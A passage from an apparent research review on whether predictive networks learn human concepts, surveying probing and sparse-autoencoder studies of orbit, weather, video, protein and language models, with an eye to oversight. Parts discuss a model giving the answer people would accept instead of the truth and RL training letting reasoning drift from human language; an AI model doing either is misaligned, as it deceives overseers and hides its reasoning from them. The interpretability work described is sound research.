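Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can create a misleading trend. Some layers have high CKA scores by chance because they spread their information over many dimensions. When researchers correct the best match across all layers, these layers can raise the chance level faster than real agreement raises the score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, at mid-depth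 or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. Shi and colleagues therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

The studies agree that vision and language models share a good deal of broad structure, but that there is little evidence their exact distances match closely.

All of these scores are also of limited use to an overseer because they average over many items and features. A real diamond and a good fake would be near neighbours in almost any network that represents images. Two networks could have identical lists of neighbours even if only one distinguishes the stones, because a small difference in one direction of activation space may not change any list. Two networks could also organise images very differently even though a linear probe can detect whether the diamond is there in both. A similarity score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular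 concept is present.

Differences in distance can also be harmless. Shi and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, two common training objectives lead to representations that rank all distances in the same order but assign them different values. Both learners have found the same relations and expressed them on different scales. Two runs of a linear autoencoder, another simple model, can also end with different distances on the same data because of their different random starting parameters. More data doesn't remove this difference, but penalising large parameters does. When Shi and colleagues tested trained networks outside the theorems' assumptions, the results contradicted several of the predictions, so the theorems identify possible causes of disagreement without establishing which are typical.

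### Shared data or a shared world

Even if networks do converge, they may do so because people supplied their data. Stakenborg (2026) makes the fullest case for this explanation in *An Ontology of Representations*. She agrees that convergence is real and expects it to continue, but denies that it shows networks are discovering divisions that exist in nature.

A vision model learns from photographs of things people thought worth photographing, and a language model learns from what people wrote about many of the same things. Both learn about cars because people drive, photograph and discuss them. The recording instruments are also designed around human senses. Cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see, at resolutions and frame rates that suit human viewers, and microphones record the range of human hearing.

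Stakenborg attributes convergence to the physical scale of the data, its human origin, and biases that network designs share, such as one towards simple and smooth solutions. None of these causes requires nature to have a single correct set of concepts. Koepke and colleagues likewise write that broad agreement between vision and language models is "expected from overlapping internet data".

Stakenborg argues that combining every available dataset, from satellite images to protein structures, might not remove the remaining differences. People built the satellites and chose what to scan, so the combined dataset would still describe the world as human instruments record it. She also argues that physics may not supply a single set of concepts for all scales.

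One of Stakenborg's examples is light, which physicists can often treat as rays. This works well when the wavelength is very small, but where many rays meet, as in the bright curve at the bottom of a cup, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness. The wave theory gives a finite answer, but physicists need additional mathematical concepts to extract the pattern from it. A learner that moved from one scale to another might therefore need new concepts instead of more precise versions of its old ones. Stakenborg suggests that networks trained only on quantum simulations or protein folding might develop concepts with no counterpart in everyday life.

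Her argument is strong because the existing experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. Models of photographs and models of captions should agree in much the same way whether the cause is nature's own divisions or people's selection of both kinds of data, so comparing more networks trained on photographs and text won't settle the question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also challenges the claim that a unified structure of reality drives convergence, using arguments from the philosophy of mental representation.

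A reader commenting on Stakenborg's essay gives experimental evidence against the purest version of her explanation. The reader trained a network to recognise which passages of text tend to occur near one another. Shuffling the order of the data removed 95% of the signal, so the network had learned about sequences, not just which words were common. The reader also reports that the same method worked on gene expression, the activity of genes in cells. On a test where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.534 for a standard similarity measure.

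The shuffling result is weak evidence against Stakenborg, because people also chose the order of the text. The gene result is more relevant, since people didn't write the genome. But that result shows only that one learning method finds useful structure in two domains, not that two learners arrive at the same concepts.

The commenter also found that convergence depends on how much the network has to compress its data. A network that could memorise its training text reached 97% accuracy on it but learned nothing that transferred to new text. The same design, trained on a collection too large to memorise, reached only about 43% accuracy but learned concepts that did transfer. This fits the earlier argument that limited resources push predictors towards general concepts, and suggests that shared data alone are not enough to produce such concepts.

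Wentworth would reply that some summaries, such as the energy and volume of a gas, depend on the physical system and not on who observes it. Stakenborg answers that physicists still have to choose a coarse-graining, and that a gas is the most favourable case. She accepts the mathematics of natural latents but disputes the further claim that the important concepts in the world generally meet the theorem's conditions.

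The theorem is compatible with both views. It assumes that agents make the same predictions about the same observations, so it applies whether the structure those observations share comes from nature or from human photographers. If many human photographs and texts each show whether something is a car, a model that explains how they are related has to determine whether it is a car.

Either kind of convergence could help overseers, because they need human concepts, whether or not those concepts also match divisions in nature. But if human selection is the main cause, convergence will help only as long as the training data keep reflecting that selection. Stakenborg points out that convergence would then depend on current training methods, which could change, for example if engineers began to train predictors mainly on readings from industrial sensors.

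## What experiments find inside trained predictors

Researchers can test whether a network contains a particular concept by training a predictor on an artificial world whose hidden variables they already know, then looking for those variables in its activations. This is more direct than using a score that compares two whole networks, which can't show whether either one contains the concept. Researchers can also calculate what an ideal predictor of the artificial world would remember. Nobody knows this for video, weather records or protein sequences, so in networks trained on such data, researchers look for quantities that scientists already use.

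### Beliefs as points in a triangle

One popular artificial world, Mess3, has three hidden states, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then shows the symbol that matches the state it is now in with probability 0.6, and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2.

An ideal observer who sees only the symbols has a belief state made up of three probabilities, one for each of the hidden states A, B and C. The probabilities add up to 1, so they fix a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B or C. Every sequence of symbols leads to such a point, and together the points form a fractal. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues reported that transformers trained only to predict the next symbol reproduce this fractal. A linear map from the transformers'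 activations gives the observer's belief state, although the training data don't include the hidden states.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a single-layer transformer arrives at these beliefs. The layer's attention mechanism first gathers information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The activations formed a different fractal from the belief states after attention, but closely matched them by the end of the layer.

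An exact observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, and each symbol's effect depends on what the observer already believes. Attention handles all the symbols at once and adds up a separate contribution from each, so its sums differ from the exact beliefs. In this version of Mess3, each step into the past multiplies a symbol's contribution by 0.55. After a long run of A's symbol, Piotrowski and colleagues' formula for the sum puts the probability of state A at about 93%, while the correct value is 82%. The small network after attention then turns these sums into nearly correct beliefs. A researcher who knew the ideal theory but looked only halfway through the layer might have concluded that the model didn't track the hidden states.

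*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which looks for belief states in pretrained language models, points out that in Mess3 the beliefs and the next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other. A linear probe that finds the beliefs therefore can't show that the network represents anything beyond those probabilities.

### Two agents in conversation

People often want to know what a particular person in a scene believes or intends, so it matters whether a predictor represents different agents separately. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by two artificial agents. Each agent receives the other's latest action, updates its own hidden memory and then acts.

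An ideal observer could keep one table with a probability for every combination of hidden facts, or a separate list of probabilities for each agent. Suppose both agents have three memory states, and the observer must also track which of three actions the second agent takes next. The joint table has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 entries, or 26 free numbers, since the entries add up to 1. The separate lists have 3 entries for the first agent and 3 × 3 = 9 for the second, which makes 2 + 8 = 10 free numbers.

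Ehrlich and colleagues proved that the separate lists lose no information if the agents start out uncorrelated and the observer sees everything that passes between them. Once the observer knows all the actions, each agent's memory depends only on its own past and what it received, so the observer learns nothing about one agent from further evidence about the other.

The trained transformers represented separate beliefs about the agents rather than one joint belief. Linear probes recovered both agents' beliefs from the last layer with an *R*² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had already found this kind of separation for processes that don't interact. Further tests had up to five agents passing messages around a ring. A joint belief about five agents takes 59,048 numbers, while separate beliefs take 40. For three or more agents,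 the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in the activations was within one of the number that separate beliefs require.

To test whether the network used these beliefs, the researchers replaced the activations representing its belief about one agent with those from a different sequence. They compared the new prediction with the one an ideal observer would make after the same change of belief. The swap closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the ideal observer's. It didn't work this well for every process they tried.

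The separation can break down when the data leave something out. Suppose you hear only one side of a phone call, in which a woman agrees to lend the caller money. Either she is generous or the caller made a good case. If you later learn that she is generous, you have less reason to think the caller was persuasive. Your beliefs about the two people now depend on each other, and separate lists can't record that dependence.

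Coarse-graining the data by hiding one agent's actions also made the network's task more complicated. In one set of artificial processes, an observer who saw both agents' actions needed 8 numbers, while an observer who saw only one agent's needed about 22. In the trained networks, the number of dimensions needed to cover 95% of the variation in activations rose in all ten comparisons, from 16 to 27 on average.

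A camera in a vault records only part of what passes between a thief and a guard, so a predictor trained on its footage may be more accurate if it mixes its estimates about the two. Each estimate could still be readable, because the probabilities for one person are sums of entries in a joint table, and addition is a linear operation. But an overseer who changed the network's estimate about the guard might also change its estimate about the thief.

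These networks were small, and the researchers knew which beliefs to look for because they had designed the agents. Ehrlich and colleagues say the pivotal next step is to find such beliefs without knowing the true ones.

### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999.

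They then fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on a new task. The new task was to output the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, the force depends on the masses of the planet and the sun, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, and on the distance *r* between them:

*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²

The fine-tuned network predicted forces poorly. To find the rule behind its predictions, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On one sample of solar systems, the best formula was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't include distance. Four other samples each gave a different formula, none of them close to Newton's. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression found the correct law every time.

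The test may have been partly unfair. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The recorded positions therefore contain little information about the mass, which the network needed to output the force, and an ideal predictor could almost ignore it. This can't fully explain the result, because three of the five formulas omit distance, which is easy to work out from the positions.

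The force test examines a single quantity, but Vafa and colleagues also devised a general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples. In one case, a walker moves along a line with five positions, and the network has learned to predict sequences of steps such as "left", "right" and "stay". The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few sequences labelled by their final position, and record the labels it predicts for other sequences. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network relies on position to generalise, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end at the same position.

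Let φ(*x*) be the true state after sequence *x*, and *m*(*x*) the label that the fine-tuned network predicts. The probe gives two scores, averaged over pairs of sequences and over labellings:

respecting state = *P*[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)]

distinguishing state = 1 − *P*[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)]

Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would score 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it. On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was always a legal step, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. The LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In a version of the probe for continuous quantities, the orbit network often treated very different solar systems alike and very similar ones differently.

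A transformer trained to predict moves in 20 million games of Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures of generalising by board position. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training hadn't made the network generalise that way. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks seemed to group together different boards that permit the same moves.

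The theory of optimal prediction allows this kind of merging when a predictor looks only one step ahead. Over a whole game, however, those boards lead to different futures, so an ideal predictor would distinguish between them.

A low score on the inductive bias probe shows that the network doesn't readily build on a concept when it learns something new, though the concept may still be in the activations. Vafa and colleagues chose this test because an ordinary probe can find several readable variables without showing which of them the network relies on. They also note that earlier probes for the Othello board gave different results depending on whether researchers described the squares by colour or relative to the player to move. A network that fails the inductive bias probe could still be usable for an overseer who only wants to read the board.

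### Why the forces were missing

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three design choices. The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained lists with an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network with such an imprecise representation of space would have difficulty calculating distances, let alone an inverse-square law.

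In smaller experiments, the quality of the map depended on the number of bins *V* and the number of training tokens *D*:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*<sup>1.33</sup> / *D*<sup>1.15</sup>

By this formula, a network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Giving the network plain coordinates avoids the problem, but small errors then build up as the network predicts from its own earlier outputs, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With well-chosen noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

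But the forces still didn't appear clearly until they changed how much of the past the network could see. If the time step Δ*t* is short, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)(Δ*t*)²

Here **r** is the position and **a** is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so only the sun's pull is left to calculate. A network given just two positions has to calculate something like that pull, but a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

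The networks did roughly this. With two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the quantities that define the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the *R*² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse quantities. This evidence comes only from probes, so it doesn't establish that either network used these quantities to make its predictions.

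An ellipse is as much a human concept as a force is. Kepler published his ellipses almost eighty years before Newton published his law of gravitation. A researcher who searched the long-memory network only for forces would have called its model incomplete, even though it contained a description that astronomers would recognise. It is less clear what Vafa and colleagues' original network contained, because its map of space was so poor.

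The network with the longer memory also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who cared only about accuracy would choose it over the network that represented forces precisely. In this case, people could get a network to learn the concept they wanted by restricting its input, but they had to know which restriction would work, and doing so made the forecasts worse.

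### Weather and protein models

Weather forecasting offers some of the best cases outside artificial worlds, because the models are accurate and meteorologists have names for what they expect to find. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicts the global weather six hours ahead from the current state and the one six hours before. It holds 512 numbers, called activations, for each of about 41,000 places. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, analysed these activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a long list of directions in activation space, called features, and describes each set of activations as a sum of only a few features. Their autoencoder had 4,096 features and used 32 at a time.

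One feature in GraphCast became active at tropical cyclones around the world. Its F1 score, which would be 1 if it marked every place inside a cyclone and nowhere else, was 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. Strengthening the feature during a forecast of Hurricane Ida made the predicted storm stronger, and weakening it made the storm weaker. Moderate changes kept the storm on roughly the same path, with a realistic balance between wind and pressure, but a 50% increase produced a runaway storm that couldn't exist. GraphCast therefore makes some use of the information this feature carries.

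Two other features rose and fell with the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. The researchers say they have shown only a correlation. The features may just follow the seasons, as sea ice does, and features from an untrained copy of GraphCast also had yearly rhythms. If the features do represent sea ice, they are a good example of a predictor inferring a hidden variable because it affects the weather.

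Information about cyclones in GraphCast is spread over several features rather than held in a single "cyclone" variable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, followed 205 cyclones and trained five separate sparse autoencoders on the same layer. Several features carried information about a storm's position, strength and pressure pattern, and some carried more than one of these. The best feature for position differed across the five autoencoders, with typical F1 scores from 0.35 to 0.51. The general arrangement stayed the same, so the information is in GraphCast itself, though its division into features depends partly on the autoencoder. In the deeper layers, the best feature matched the storm's position six hours later better than its current position.

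Searches in Aurora, another weather model, gave more mixed results. In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) found that a linear probe could tell land from sea almost perfectly, but a map of land and sea is one of Aurora's inputs. The probe caught 95% of unusually hot places when "hot" meant the top quarter of temperatures, but only 80% when it meant the top hundredth. This drop may come from the probe rather than from Aurora, because rarer cases give a probe fewer examples to learn from.

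Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, looked for storms in the activations of a small version of Aurora. The main pattern was the season, and stormy days overlapped with calm ones instead of forming a distinct group. The researchers had only 17 stormy days, which they identified by wind speed alone, and they averaged the activations over the whole United States, which could easily hide a single storm.

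Protein language models show a gap like the one in the orbit study. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and these models learn to predict missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, reports that the models group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water, although neither property is given to the models. The models also recover which parts of the chain touch after folding, because parts that touch tend to mutate together. But according to the review, they don't represent the forces that make the protein fold. Information about which parts touch helps a model fill in a missing amino acid, and the model can use it without representing the forces that hold those parts together.

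### A ball in a closed box

Video models resemble the SmartVault more closely. V-JEPA 2, a JEPA from Meta, has an encoder that summarises small patches of video and a predictor that fills in the summaries of hidden patches. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, searched the encoder for basic physical variables. Probes could read a ball's speed from the early layers, and its direction from about a third of the way through. At the same depth, the probes' accuracy at distinguishing possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95%.

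The encoder held the direction of motion in a different part of its activation space from the information that separates possible from impossible events, whereas a program that simulates physics would store direction once and use it for everything. Direction was also spread over some 40 to 50 dimensions. Changing one dimension left the probes' reading more than 80 degrees from the target direction, while changing all of them together brought it within half a degree. A person can therefore read this concept easily but would find it hard to control. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that linear probes could also recover the strength of gravity from three video generators, even though the generators' input didn't reveal it.

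Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a hidden object. In one of their artificial scenes, an opaque box closes over a ball and moves away. A linear probe on the encoder's summaries of the closed box detected whether the ball was inside with 91–100% accuracy for three and a half seconds. Then they had the predictor fill in the inside of the box as it opened. After a half-second delay, the same kind of probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictions, and after longer delays it found the ball in none.

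An overseer who examined only the predictor's output in this way would conclude that the model had lost the information about the ball, although examining the encoder would reveal it. The output also contained the information, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball in that place. When Xie and Alanwar trained a new probe on the output itself, the probe distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from the control scenes at least 99% of the time.

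Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia that predicts a clip piece by piece, did better when the box stayed still. It predicted that the ball would be in the box in 97% of scenes after one second and in 87% after two. Like V-JEPA 2, it failed when the box moved. Most things in ordinary video stay where they were last seen, so a model can predict well on average without learning that a moving container carries its contents with it.

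After only 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes with containers, V-JEPA 2 did predict the ball in every test scene, and in 85–97% of scenes with natural backgrounds. But it had learned something closer to an assumption that the ball was there than a memory of it. In a related test, where the end of the clip showed that a hidden ball had gone, it still predicted the ball for much of the gap. The training also raised its score on a standard test of intuitive physics from 84% to 93%, but similar training without the container task raised it just as much. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

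### Looking for what is already known

Only the orbit network is a clear case of an accurate predictor that lacks human concepts, and its retrained versions suggest that a network can predict orbits using ellipses instead of forces. V-JEPA 2's predictor stopped representing the ball because it predicted badly. A model that correctly predicted what appears when boxes open would have to represent the ball in some form, so this failure might disappear as video models improve, but it would return for any object whose box never opens in the training data.

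The successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because nearly every search began with a concept the researcher already had. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since probing requires people to know in advance what they are looking for. A network could contain every variable on a physicist's list and still rely mostly on other variables to make its forecasts.

Sparse autoencoders partly solve this problem because they start from the network's own activations, but people still decide which features to examine. MacMillan and Ouellette selected features that had a daily or yearly rhythm or that matched existing maps of storms, and they could name only a small fraction of the 4,096 features. Some of the others followed the mesh of points on which GraphCast does its calculations and often had nothing to do with the weather. These are small examples of variables that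 no meteorologist would have thought to look for.

A failed search rules out a concept only in the form that the researchers tested. For example, one probe failed to detect the ball in the box, but another detected it. Results for the orbit networks also changed when the test was for ellipses.

Cyclones, forces and hidden balls also have exact definitions, so researchers could check every answer against a simulator or a weather record, and none of these studies looked for a concept like consent.

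## Why training on human text is a special case

The concept of consent is very useful for predicting what people write about operations, but almost useless for predicting footage of them. Suppose a news story describes a surgeon who removed a patient's ovary while operating on her appendix. The next paragraph may be about her recovery if she had agreed to this beforehand, but is more likely to mention a lawyer if she hadn't. The story may never use the word "consent", and the evidence could be a signature, a remark to a nurse or a phone call to her sister. A model that can work out from any of these whether she agreed can predict the paragraph with one rule instead of many.

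The strongest reason to expect human concepts in language models is that people used those concepts to write the training text. When a reporter judges that a patient did not consent and chooses words accordingly, the concept of consent helps to produce the story. The concepts of harm, fairness and cruelty shape text in the same way.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as learning the compressed model of the world that people already have. The paper cites an estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour expresses about ten. Writers leave out nearly everything they sense, and their concepts determine what they keep.

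Text is still an imperfect record of what people think. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well language models represent the past, warns that written records are a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. Modelling the writer's concepts helps prediction, but so does learning many other patterns in text, such as a newspaper's tendency to end medical stories by mentioning a lawyer.

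### A theorem about the next word

Liu and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. They assume that a set of hidden concepts *c*, each with a limited number of possible values, generates the text. If *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next token (a word or part of a word), then:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*x* | *c*) *P*(*y* | *c*) *P*(*c*)

Anyone who knew the concepts would therefore learn nothing more about the next token from the earlier text. This is the mediation condition from the theory of natural latents. Grammar and word order also affect the next token, so the condition requires *c* to include them as well as consent.

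A language model's final layer produces a list of numbers *f*(*x*) for the text so far, and the model has another list *g*(*y*) for each token. It gives each token a probability proportional to exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)). The theorem says that if these probabilities are exactly right, then under certain conditions:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* [log *P*(*c* = *c*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*)]<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*

Here *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, ... are all the possible combinations of concepts, *A* is a fixed matrix and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. The brackets contain the logarithms of the probabilities an ideal reader would give each combination after reading *x*. The model's final state is then a linear mixture of those logarithms, which would help explain why linear probes so often find concepts in language models.

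The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives, for any combination *c*:

log *P*(*y* | *x*) = log *P*(*c* | *x*) + log *P*(*y* | *c*) − log *P*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

Liu and colleagues average both sides over *c* with weights *P*(*c* | *y*), which leaves the left side unchanged. On the right, the first term becomes a mixture of the log probabilities that the theorem is about, the second becomes a constant for each token, and the third is left over. They then subtract the equation for one reference token from the equations for the others, which removes the normalising constant in the model's probabilities. This gives a set of linear equations for *f*(*x*).

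The diversity condition ensures that these equations have a solution. If *f*(*x*) contains 4,096 numbers, it requires 4,097 tokens whose lists *g*(*y*) differ from one another in 4,096 independent directions. This requirement is mild because vocabularies are large and randomly initialised lists almost certainly satisfy it.

Near-invertibility is needed to deal with the leftover term. Let *ε* be the probability that the most likely combination of concepts is wrong, given the text and its next token:

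*ε* = 1 − max<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

When *ε* is close to 0, the text almost determines every concept. Liu and colleagues argue that the leftover term then vanishes if swapping one chosen token for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, with or without the context. But *A* depends on how much those probabilities change from token to token. The part of the equation that contains the concepts may therefore shrink along with the leftover term, and the theorem doesn't establish which shrinks faster.

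The theorem also assumes that human concepts generate the text. Its equations don't require the variables to be human concepts, and any others that fit would do equally well. Suppose two of the concepts are "she agreed" and "she signed". We could replace "she signed" with "her signature correctly shows whether she agreed". The same four combinations would have new names, and the theorem would still hold. It can therefore explain how a network would represent human concepts if they generate the text, but it can't establish that they do.

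Near-invertibility is also a strong assumption. If nobody writes anything that depends on whether the diamond is real, the text doesn't determine whether it is, and *ε* isn't close to 0.

Finally, the theorem covers only the last layer. Liu and colleagues note that linear representations of concepts often appear in the middle layers and sometimes fade before the last one, but they leave the middle layers to future work. This is a significant gap for oversight because researchers often probe the middle layers.

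### Pairs of words

Nobody can list all the concepts behind real text, so Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem. They used 27 contrasts, each with a list of word pairs such as "accept" and "accepts", "Austria" and "Vienna", or "April" and "avril". For each contrast, they found the average difference between the model's states for the two words, and separately trained a linear classifier to tell the words apart. The classifier should align with the difference for its own contrast but not with those for the other 26.

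This was roughly the result in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families. In Pythia and Llama 2, it held when the researchers used half of each list to find the difference and the other half to train the classifier. However, two methods of separating the same groups of points will often agree, whatever caused the separation, so the result is only weak evidence for the theorem.

Most of the 27 contrasts concern grammar or translation. A test on Pythia added eight more, including good and bad, authentic and fake, and dangerous and harmless, and found a similar pattern. These eight are closer to what an overseer needs, but a model can distinguish the word "dangerous" from "harmless" without being able to tell whether a plan is dangerous.

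Liu and colleagues also tried to check near-invertibility. The theorem needs an *ε* close to 0, but their stand-in for *ε* was above about 0.75 in 95% of cases. They estimated the size of the leftover term by multiplying the difference between tokens by |log *ε*|, and got at most 0.09. That estimate is small mainly because |log 0.75| is small. With an *ε* of 0.001, the same differences would give up to 2. The stand-in is also a poor measure because it forces the probabilities of 27 contrasts to sum to 1, even though the contrasts don't exclude one another. So the check leaves unclear whether real text meets the condition.

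### Harmful, or called harmful

Predicting text rewards a model for learning what people would write. People usually call harmful things harmful, so a model that has learned "people would call this harmful" will mostly give the same answers as one that has learned "this is harmful". Old books are a good place to look for cases where the answers differ.

Talkie is a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on English text published before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) had it complete sentences about moral questions. Talkie described striking or spanking a child who misbehaves as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". That reason is a claim about how spanking affects children, and changes in public opinion don't affect whether it is true. A model could predict the books of 1930 very well by learning that their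 writers approved of spanking, even if spanking didn't prevent worse behavior.

Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers to ten of the study's twelve questions. The researchers chose contested questions, some from a list of those on which opinion had changed most, so the two models would probably disagree less often on moral questions in general. Talkie's answers matched the majority view in the oldest available Gallup surveys on only five of eight questions, though all of those surveys are more recent than its training data. GPT-5.5 also differs from Talkie in much more than the date of its training text. A cleaner comparison would use the companion model listed in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, which has the same design and amount of training computation and is intended for comparing old text with modern text.

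A model can write in a factual tone without tracking facts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers prompted the larger one with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, it continued in the style of a demographer but invented the figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 Jews in the whole province three lines away. It had learned to write like a columnist of the time. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained on old Chinese texts reproduces their outlook on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

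Still, facts affect text in ways that writers don't intend. A doctor's notes from 1930 might record that a boy's father beat him and what became of the boy. A model would predict the end of such notes better if it knew what beatings do to children, even if every doctor of the time approved of beating them. Keeping beliefs apart from facts also helps a model predict text, because novels, trials and news reports are full of people who are mistaken. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested this with short stories in which a character believes that an object is one colour when it is really another. When a question about the colour didn't mention the character, the models tended to give the real colour.

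*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for the same separation inside Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had the model play historical figures who held beliefs now known to be false, such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones, and set its scale so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones 1. After further training on a figure's answers, the model adopted the figure's identity 98% of the time. It wrote what the figure would have said, but its internal representation of truth hardly changed, with the figure's false beliefs scoring only 0.05 higher than before.

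This is good evidence that a language model can represent what some people believe separately from what is true. It doesn't show that the model can separate the two for mistakes people make today. Modern researchers labelled the probe's examples, so the truth and the modern consensus agree in nearly all of them. A direction in activation space that represented "educated people now accept this" instead of truth would pass the same test.

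A model can also represent a claim as true because its training text asserts it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that stated invented facts, and standard truth probes then classified those facts much like real ones. Stricter probes could still distinguish all but the most plausible invented facts from real ones. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that such probes measure the model's own belief, which may be wrong.

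How much the difference between what people would say and what is true matters depends on the concept. If an act is cruel partly because of how people would respond to it, a good forecast of what informed people would say is close to what an overseer wants. Whether the diamond is in the room doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, so when a theft is too complicated for people to follow, a forecast of their opinion is just the human simulator's answer, which can be wrong.

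### Data that nobody wrote

Models that predict video, sensor readings or robot actions get less help from people's concepts, because no writer has already described the scene. Liu and colleagues make this contrast with vision models, though only as a discussion point. By their figures, if a model had to predict everything that reaches a person's senses, the ten bits per second of human behaviour would be about one part in 100 million of the raw data. This ratio overstates the gap because much of that data is repetitive and easy to predict, but most of the remaining prediction error would still concern light, sound and movement.

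Human choices also shape video, since people decide what to film. This is one explanation for why vision and language models partly agree. But choosing to film an operation reveals much less about consent than writing about it does. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) found that the relations among concepts in language models stay consistent across contexts, but left open whether the same is true of vision-based models.

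Training a model on both text and video should still reward it for learning about consent, because the concept helps it predict the text. But the model wouldn't necessarily apply the concept to the video. It could use the fact that a patient agreed to an operation to predict a written account, and use the movements of the surgeon's hands to predict the footage, without connecting the two unless some of the data required it to, as captions and spoken dialogue might.

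### Rewards for right answers

Most leading language models now go through reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. In one common form, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning is written.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how far such training can take a model from human language. For a question *x*, let *P*<sub>human</sub> be the probabilities of what a person would write and π the model's probabilities. They define the model's drift as:

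drift = average over *x* of *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P*<sub>human</sub>(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))

The divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much more surprised someone would be by human writing, on average, if they predicted it using the model's probabilities rather than the true ones. Sullivan and Koller proved that training on outcomes sets no upper limit on this divergence, while training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does. They also proved that wherever engineers cap the divergence, a looser cap would allow a higher reward.

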